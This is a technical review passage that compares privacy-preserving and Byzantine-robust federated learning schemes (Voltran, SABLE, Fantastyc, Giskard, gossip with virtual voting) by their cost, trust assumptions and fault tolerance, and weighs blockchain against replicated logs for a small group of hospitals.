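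Wang and colleagues compared Voltran with three earlier schemes. BatchCrypt uses Paillier, a homomorphic encryption method that supports only addition. A scheme by Liu et al. uses Shamir's secret sharing, as Ekiden's committee does for its key. Each client splits its update into shares, and adding up everyone's shares gives shares of the total. SEAR, the third, uses one enclave.

| Scheme | Test | Aggregation, scheme / Voltran | Whole round, scheme / Voltran |
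|---|---|---|---|
| BatchCrypt | AlexNet, 50 clients | 1.1 / 0.18 s | 27.5 / 15.6 s |
| Liu et al. | ResNet18, 500 clients | 2,039 / 10.2 s | 3,058 / 279.6 s |
| SEAR | ResNet18, 500 clients | 16.4 / 10.2 s | 1,033 / 279.6 s |

BatchCrypt took six times as long as Voltran to aggregate, but only 1.8 times as long to complete a round. Aggregation accounts for less than one second of the 12-second difference per round, and the rest presumably comes from encrypting, decrypting and sending larger messages. Over 50 rounds, BatchCrypt would add about ten minutes. That seems a short delay to accept for not having to trust a processor, at least for a 4.76 MB model with five participants per round.

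The 200-fold speed-up that Wang and colleagues advertise comes from the comparison with Liu et al. However, Voltran's times here, as in the comparison with SEAR, seem to be for 100 clients. Going by Voltran's measured times for 500 clients, a round with several enclaves was 29 times as fast as secret sharing, and a round with one enclave was 3 times as fast. For aggregation alone, Voltran with one enclave was 44 times as fast.

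Wang and colleagues reran the other schemes with the original models and datasets and equally strong keys. This is fairer than copying times from papers that used other hardware, but a rerun may be less well tuned than the original, and simulated clients don't show the effect of real connections. In DIST-FL's tests, multi-party computation was slightly faster than the enclave-based design for a 0.9 MB model.

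All these tests used plain averaging, so a group that trusts its members to send honest updates can do without an enclave if it accepts slower rounds. Doing without an enclave is much harder with robust aggregation.

### A trimmed mean on encrypted updates

Choffrut, Sirdey and colleagues (2023), in *SABLE*, presented a homomorphic version of the trimmed mean. A program can't sort encrypted numbers in the usual way, because it can't see which of two numbers is larger. SABLE instead calculates an encrypted rank for each client's value $v_i$ by comparing it with all the others:

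$$r_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[v_j < v_i]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is an encrypted 1 if the condition holds and an encrypted 0 otherwise. An extra rule breaks ties. With $n$ clients, of whom up to $f$ are malicious, the server then adds up the values with middle ranks:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \le r_i \le n-f-1]\; v_i$$

If five clients send 3, 9, 4, 2 and 5 and $f = 1$, the ranks are 1, 4, 2, 0 and 3. The server adds the middle three values, 3, 4 and 5, without learning any of them. The clients decrypt the total of 12 and divide it by three themselves, because division is impractical on encrypted numbers. Because this method compares every pair of values, going from five clients to 15 made each parameter take ten times as long.

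Akram and colleagues compared their Secret Network contract with SABLE on a network of 79,510 parameters for MNIST, with 15 clients, five of them malicious. The contract computed the trimmed mean in 2.96 seconds, while SABLE needed 1,040. But the SABLE figure is for a single processor core, and the SABLE paper also gives faster times:

| SABLE set-up | Time | Compared with the contract |
|---|---|---|
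| One core | 1,040 s | 351 times as long |
| 16 or more cores | 74 s | 25 times as long |
| 16 cores, using 11 randomly chosen clients | 39 s | 15 times as long |

With 11 clients and $f = 5$, the trimmed mean is the median, so the last row uses the contract's time for the median, 2.61 seconds. SABLE's times for many cores were probably calculated rather than measured, since Choffrut and colleagues used a 14-core laptop processor and their CIFAR-10 times halve almost exactly with each doubling from 16 cores to 64. A real server might not scale as well, but a factor of 15 to 25 is still a better estimate of what the enclave saves here than 351.

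The test also used only two bits per parameter. This helps SABLE by reducing the computation needed for encrypted comparisons, and it keeps the updates small enough for Secret Network. With two bits, SABLE still matched the accuracy of ordinary 32-bit training on MNIST, but it needed four bits on CIFAR-10. Each aggregation for a CIFAR-10 network of 712,854 parameters took 125 minutes on one core with nine clients. ResNet18 has about 16 times as many parameters, so each aggregation would take around 33 hours at the same rate.

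SABLE's reported upload of 5 KB per client can't be right, because 79,510 parameters at two bits each take about 19 KB before encryption. Akram and colleagues report that same size for their own updates. In a separate sorting test, Choffrut and colleagues measured at least 210 bytes per encrypted number. At that rate, an MNIST update would take about 17 MB. The encryption settings differ, but the real upload is probably several megabytes.

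The two systems also protect against different threats. SABLE's server must follow the protocol and not collude with any client, since every client can decrypt the others' updates. On Secret Network, validators check one another's results, and clients can't decrypt each other's updates. The enclave also runs Krum, which Choffrut and colleagues consider hard to implement efficiently on encrypted updates of this size.

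### Fantastyc

Servers can also protect the result by checking one another, with no encryption of the updates and no enclaves. Boitier, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastyc*, describe a system with $2f+1$ servers, of which up to $f$ may be malicious. A round works like this:

1. The participants train the current model and send signed updates to all the servers.
2. Each server checks that the client belongs in this round, stores the update and sends the other servers a signed hash. Signatures from $f+1$ servers form a certificate, which guarantees that at least one honest server checked and stored the update.
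3. When a server has enough certificates, it writes the set to a blockchain. The first valid set counts, so all honest servers aggregate the same updates.
4. Each server computes the coordinate-wise median. It signs another server's model if that model is close enough to its own, and $f+1$ signatures certify the model.
5. The clients download the model from any storage machine and check its hash.

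The servers accept small differences to allow for rounding. A malicious server could use this tolerance to shift the model slightly in every round. Computing with whole numbers would prevent this.

A malicious server can also influence step 3 by choosing which certificates to include. Suppose 20 of 50 participants are malicious and a round needs 30 updates. The server can include all 20 malicious updates and only 10 honest ones, which gives the attackers a majority. Requiring 41 updates would prevent this, but the attackers could then stop the round by sending nothing. With $K$ participants, $c$ of them malicious, the required number $m$ has to satisfy

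$$2c+1 \le m \le K-c,$$

so $K$ must be at least $3c+1$. Boitier and colleagues state that $2c+1$ participants are enough for the median, but that holds only if the honest updates all get into the set. With 50 participants, the safe limit is 16 attackers instead of 24. DIST-FL avoids this problem because its servers supply any updates the leader lacks.

Boitier and colleagues tested the median with 50 participants on handwritten digits. The attackers reversed their updates and made them five times as large. With 20 attackers, the median reached 94.7% accuracy and FedAvg 10%, the same as guessing. These updates are easy to recognise as outliers, so the test is weak evidence of how the median would handle subtler attacks.

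The main weakness is privacy, because every server reads every update. Boitier and colleagues suggest that clients train on pictures disguised with InstaHide, which blends each picture with several others and randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. This makes the originals harder to reconstruct, but it doesn't give a guarantee like differential privacy's. Blending four pictures at a time lowered the median's accuracy from 96.7% to 92.0% without attackers, and from 94.7% to 89.7% with 20 attackers.

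The system ran on rented machines in Europe, Asia and the United States, with a model of 12 MB. The table gives the total for 500 rounds:

| Servers | Malicious servers tolerated | 50 participants | 100 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.4 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 4 | 1 | 5 hours | 9.4 hours |
| 16 | 5 to 7 | 13 hours | 15.3 hours |

If the same 16 servers also run the blockchain, only five can be faulty, because the blockchain tolerates fewer faults. Above 16 servers, the machines ran short of resources and rounds became much slower. With four servers, training took only about 1.5 times as long as with one, so this is a practical way to protect the model if the updates don't have to be secret.

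### Giskard

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, June 2026) keeps the updates secret and also removes the server. It finds the median of each parameter by binary search. At each step, every party answers whether its value is at or below a given number, and the system counts the yeses and halves the range that can contain the median.

If the values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 9.0 and the starting range is −16 to 16, Giskard first checks 0. No value is at or below 0, so the median must be higher. Giskard then checks 8, and four values are at or below it, so the median must be at most 8. Checking 4, 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 in the same way narrows the range to between 1 and 1.125, which contains the true median of 1.1.

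This approach suits secret computation because each party makes the comparison on its own machine, and the others only add up zeros and ones. To keep its answer secret, a party splits it into shares for a small, randomly chosen committee. The committee checks that the answer $b$ is 0 or 1 by computing $b(1-b)$ on the shares, which must give 0. A malicious party can lie about its answer, but this changes the count by at most one. The committees form a tree and pass their secret totals upwards. The top committee adds random noise for differential privacy and reveals only the noisy count.

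Giskard tolerates malicious parties if they make up less than a quarter of the total. Each random committee must also be less than a quarter malicious, so the committees have to be larger when there are more attackers.

Touat and colleagues calculated how much traffic the busiest party would handle to compute the median of a single parameter, based on the messages their program sends and assuming 10% attackers and ten questions. The total was 392 GB with 1,000 parties and 1.99 TB with a million. The design scales well, since traffic grows only fivefold when the number of parties grows a thousandfold, and a design with a single committee needs hundreds of times more traffic at the largest sizes. But traffic also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the 79,510-parameter MNIST model would need about 31 petabytes with 1,000 parties, and one round would take almost eight years over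 a one-gigabit connection.

The noise also makes Giskard unsuitable for small groups. According to the privacy proof, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{T\,d\,q}{2\rho}}$$

for $T$ rounds, $d$ parameters and $q$ questions per parameter, where a smaller $\rho$ means more privacy. For one round of the MNIST model with ten questions and a loose guarantee of $\varepsilon = 10$, $\rho$ is about 1.55 and the noise is around 500. A count of ten hospitals would disappear in it completely.

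Touat and colleagues tested accuracy without running the cryptography. With 100 parties, 25 of them malicious, Giskard's median reached 93% accuracy on MNIST under the Fall of Empires attack when the data were moderately uneven. When the data were extremely uneven, it fell to 18%, compared with 47% for the trimmed mean. In another test, with 11,850 parties and 24% attackers, adding noise to the counts gave 63% accuracy under Fall of Empires, compared with at most 16% when each party added noise to its own update. That result used $\varepsilon = 100$, which guarantees practically no privacy.

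### Gossip and virtual voting

Clients can also pass models directly to one another, a method called gossip. *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (Taherpour and Wang, July 2026) describes a gossip design that adds a way to agree on which models count. In each step, a node sends one model to one neighbour. Both nodes sign a receipt containing hashes of their previous records and send it to a group of full nodes. In the tests, 40% of the nodes were full nodes.

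Together, the receipts form a graph of which node had seen which models at each step. In a process called virtual voting, full nodes apply a fixed rule to this graph to work out how each node would vote on a model, so the nodes don't need to send votes. The full nodes then exchange short lists of the models they have confirmed, and a model counts if more than two thirds of them confirm it. The safety proof requires that fewer than a third of the full nodes are Byzantine, and the design assumes a similar limit for all nodes.

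The vote establishes where a model came from but not whether it is harmful, so each node also filters the models. It rejects those whose length or direction differs too much from earlier accepted updates, and later compares the remaining models' answers on its own private data. In a simulation with 15 nodes, two malicious and one that kept resending old updates, these checks caught 288 of 300 bad models on MNIST. The attacks were unusual lengths, wrong directions, backdoors and old updates, which the filters are designed to detect, and the attack from "A Little Is Enough" would be a harder test.

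This design gives the least privacy. Nodes send models unencrypted, and a round ends only when most nodes have seen more than two thirds of the models. With 100 nodes, each would need at least 66 models from others, a 2.8 GB download per round for ResNet18. A node accepts at most one model per step, so even at 50 megabits per second, the fastest connection in the simulation, the round would take more than seven minutes.

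Taherpour and Wang report that increasing the number of nodes from five to 100 made their language-model rounds 3.6 times as long, compared with 7.9 and 12.2 times for two blockchain designs. Each figure is relative to that system's own time with five nodes, so the figures show how the systems scale but not which is fastest.

### What a blockchain adds when the members know one another

Wang and colleagues argue that a smart contract can settle disputes automatically, while a system without a blockchain would need a trusted third party. They also want to use the contract to pay clients and enclave operators. These are good reasons to use a blockchain when strangers train a model together, but ten hospitals that already have a legal agreement mainly need a shared record that no single hospital can change.

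A public chain lets outsiders check the record, and the members don't have to run the chain themselves. But the members pay fees and depend on people who have no interest in the project. On Secret Network, holders of a simple majority of the staked currency can approve a change after seven days of voting, and the hospitals would have a say only if they bought some of that currency. A public chain makes most sense for an open project that pays its participants.

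In a **permissioned chain**, the members run the nodes themselves and have smart contracts and tools for managing membership. The chain needs a Byzantine-tolerant protocol such as PBFT, not Raft. Speed is rarely a problem if the models are stored off the chain. Boitier and colleagues cite about 430 transactions per second for Tendermint with 128 nodes, while Fantastyc needs one transaction per round.

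A **small replicated log** keeps only the agreed list of entries. Four hospitals could run one with PBFT and tolerate one dishonest member, without enclaves, a currency or a contract language. The aggregation program must then enforce the rules that a contract would otherwise check. For a small, known group this is probably the best choice, because there is less to maintain and less that can go wrong. Fantastyc could also use such a log, since its chain mostly registers clients, orders sets of updates and records rewards.

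If all the hospitals colluded, they could rewrite a private log, which might worry a regulator. The hospitals can guard against this by regularly publishing a hash of the log on a public chain. BlockFLA, an earlier system that Boitier and colleagues describe, links a private chain to a public one for accountability. At the Ethereum prices used earlier, storing one hash costs about $1.20 plus the basic transaction fee.

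### Which design suits which group

The table leaves out zkFL-Health, because the version its developers timed still depends on an enclave.

| Approach | Main assumptions | Who else can read an update | Tolerated faults | Cost | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltran with a robust rule | Unbroken enclaves and an honest committee | Nobody outside the enclaves | Malicious clients up to the rule's limit | 46 s to average 50 ResNet18 updates in one enclave | Large models, secret updates and some malicious clients |
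| DIST-FL | Unbroken enclaves and an honest majority of hosts | Nobody outside the enclaves | $f$ of $2f+1$ hosts, and malicious clients up to the rule's limit | About twice the time of one enclave | Groups that fear withheld updates or replay |
| BatchCrypt | Honest clients and a server that follows the protocol | Nobody, if the keys stay secret | No malicious clients | Rounds 1.8 times as long as Voltran's | A few organisations that trust one another but not the server |
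| SABLE | A server that follows the protocol and doesn't collude with clients | Nobody | Less than half of the clients | 74 s for 79,510 parameters on 16 cores | About a dozen clients with a small model |
| Fantastyc | An honest majority of servers and a working ledger | All the servers | $f$ of $2f+1$ servers, and just under a third of participants | 1.5 times the time of one server, with four servers | Updates that aren't sensitive, and servers run by different organisations |
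| Giskard | Reliable identities and messages that arrive on time | Nobody | Less than a quarter of the parties | 392 GB for one number with 1,000 parties | Very large groups that need a few private statistics |
| Gossip with virtual voting | Reliable identities and a well-connected network | Every node that receives it | Less than a third of all nodes and of full nodes | Each node downloads about two thirds of the models | Small models without secrets, and no organisation to run servers |
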